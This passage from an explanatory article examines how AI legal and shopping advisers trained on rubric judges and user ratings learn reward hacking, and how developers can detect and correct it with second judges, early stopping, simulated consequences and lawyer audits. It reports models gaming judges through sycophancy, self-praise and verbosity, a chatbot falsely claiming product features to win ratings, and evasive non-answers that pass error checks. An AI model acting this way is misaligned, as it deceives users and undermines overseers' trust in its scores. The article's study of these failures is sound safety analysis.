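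Model judges can also share the weaknesses of human raters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the tricks models learn to raise their scores. It introduces a test system in which researchers give the judge a known bias and check whether the model being trained learns to exploit it. Replacing lay raters with a model judge could therefore bring back the preference for manner that the rubric was supposed to remove.

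Even with a better judge, the rubric may leave out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

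This probably happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training produced longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

The result has limits. The judges without rubrics were also language models, so they may have their own biases, although a bias towards longer answers would have favoured the trained model. The rubrics came from an automated collection, and human-written ones might be more balanced. In HealthBench, errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight, which is better but still a minority. Each training setup ran only once.

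Developers have several possible remedies, with varying evidence:

- *A stronger judge.* This roughly halved the fall in overall quality, but it costs much more to run.
- *A second judge as a check.* *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family re-mark answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between the two judges is a sign that the model is learning to please the first one.
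- *Stopping early.* Mahmoud and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce its rubric-guided answers when it couldn't see the rubric. This stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, so it could tell a developer when to stop without a second judge.
- *Automatic checks where possible.* *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which a mix of automatic checks and rubrics worked better than either alone. For the worker, a program could check the date while a rubric covers the rest.

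Giving errors more weight is the obvious remedy for incomplete rubrics, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave it for future work. Gunjal and colleagues' finding on pitfalls suggests that people who know the subject would need to choose the specific errors to penalise. An employment lawyer would know to penalise "six months" for a September dismissal, whereas a general instruction to avoid misinformation would leave the judge to find that mistake alone.

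### Ratings after the consequences

Users could judge advice much better if they rated it after seeing what happened. But waiting is slow, and letting people miss real deadlines to improve a chatbot would be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead. A user talks to the model and makes a decision, another model predicts the result, and the user or a stand-in then rates the advice.

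The method works because the simulator receives only the facts and the user's decision, not the conversation, so exaggeration can't improve the simulated result. An immediate rating depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and a model can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

Most of the experiments were about shopping. The user needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the specifications. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Language models played the users in training. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the users' actual benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

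Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot twice, first after deciding whether to buy a product and again after those who bought one had learned whether it met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
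| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differ, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have missed the problem. Immediate ratings had no significant correlation with people's actual benefit for the chatbot trained on them, but they did for the other chatbot. If 100 people used each one, the p-values imply correlations with magnitudes of about 0.07 and 0.34, respectively. Training a model on ratings can therefore remove the information they carry about quality.

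This is the best evidence that changing when people give feedback can correct a reward, but it comes from a very simple setting. The people chose from three products, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and the simulator had the true specifications. A legal simulator would need to apply the law correctly. If it wrongly applied the six-month limit to a September dismissal, it would show the worker a successful claim in March. She would then reward the wrong answer, and the advice model would learn from an error it couldn't have caused.

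Another weakness is that people may not learn of opportunities they missed. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so they never found out whether they had passed up a good product. Similarly, a client whose adviser wrongly talks her out of a strong claim never finds out that the claim was strong, and she may always be grateful to have avoided a hearing.

A good simulator could do better than real life here because it can show what would have happened otherwise. It could show a client that her settlement was 30% below the usual amount for similar claims. It could also run the same hearing 50 times and show how often she won, which would reduce the effect of luck. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the rater the full facts instead of a partial result, and in the shopping task this aligned satisfaction with benefit. But they acknowledge that long, complex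 situations will need more elaborate simulations, and many legal disputes are long and complex.

### Lawyers checking a sample

The last design leaves the user ratings as they are and uses a small expert audit to find out how wrong they are. Suppose that users approve 84% of 10,000 legal answers. Lawyers then check a random 400 of them, without seeing the users' ratings, and get these results:

| | Lawyer passes | Lawyer fails | Total |
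|---|---|---|---|
| User approved | 264 | 72 | 336 |
| User disapproved | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Users were too generous in 72 cases and too harsh in 16, so their approval rate overstates correctness by (72 − 16)/400, or 14 points. The corrected rate is 84 − 14 = 70%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the 10,000 ratings with the much larger uncertainty in the correction:

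√(0.84 × 0.16/10,000 + (0.22 − 0.14²)/400) ≈ 2.3 points

Here 0.22 is the share of answers on which user and lawyer disagreed (88 out of 400). The lawyers' 400 verdicts alone give a pass rate of 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), also about 2.3 points. Used this way, the 10,000 user ratings add almost no precision to the estimate of how many answers are correct.

The ratings are still useful. Lawyers passed 79% of the answers that users approved and only 25% of those they didn't. Estimating the two pass rates separately and then combining them could reduce the error to about 2.1 points, the same improvement as nearly 90 extra checks by a lawyer. Disapproved answers are also a good place to look for failures, but a developer who investigated only those would miss most of them. Scaled up to all 10,000 answers, the audit results imply about 3,000 failures, and users approved 1,800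 of them.

At 15 minutes an answer, 400 checks take 100 hours, which is short enough for a developer to repeat the audit before each release. An audit before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have given OpenAI a measure that didn't depend on users' thumbs-up ratings. Audits need repeating because the relationship between ratings and correctness can change, as it seems to have done in the shopping experiment. A correction of 14 points for one model may therefore be far too small for the next.

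An audit can't supply a reward for every answer, and it may well miss rare catastrophic mistakes. If one answer in 500 contains such a mistake, there is a 45% chance that a sample of 400 contains none. Developers would have to search for these mistakes separately, for example by testing the model on questions where a small detail changes the law.

The lawyers can also be wrong. PRBench's agreement figures suggested that an expert misjudges about one criterion in eight. If lawyers made mistakes at the same rate on whole answers, in both directions, a true pass rate of 76% would look like 70%:

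0.88 × 0.763 + 0.12 × 0.237 ≈ 0.70

That six-point bias is more than twice the standard error, and checking more answers wouldn't reduce it. Having a second lawyer mark some of the same answers would at least show how often the two lawyers disagree.

### Gates and evasive answers

Strict standards may also teach a model to avoid answering. "Time limits in employment cases are strict, so please speak to a solicitor" doesn't tell the worker her deadline, but it contains no legal error. If the lawyers only look for errors, this answer passes any check of correctness and can then rank highest because of a sympathetic tone.

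A gate that only forbids errors encourages evasion, so correctness should include completeness, as the definition of technical quality does. Under Harvey's gate, an agent that leaves out a required point fails the task. But requiring more content made the answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study longer and less accurate. A gate that only requires content encourages padding, so a good gate should both require content and forbid errors.

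How cautious a model should be also depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if p − k(1 − p) is above zero, that is, if p exceeds k/(1 + k). With no penalty, it should always guess. With k = 1 it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 9 only when it is more than 90% sure. A developer can therefore set a higher threshold for questions about limitation periods than for questions about what to bring to a meeting.

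But an answer can be useful without being certain. PRBench has a category for handling uncertainty, which rewards answers that state their assumptions, ask for missing facts or explain how the advice would change. A model that wasn't sure which limit applied could tell the worker to treat 27 December as her deadline and to ring Acas this week to check. This gives her a definite date, and she loses nothing by acting early if the model has the rule wrong.
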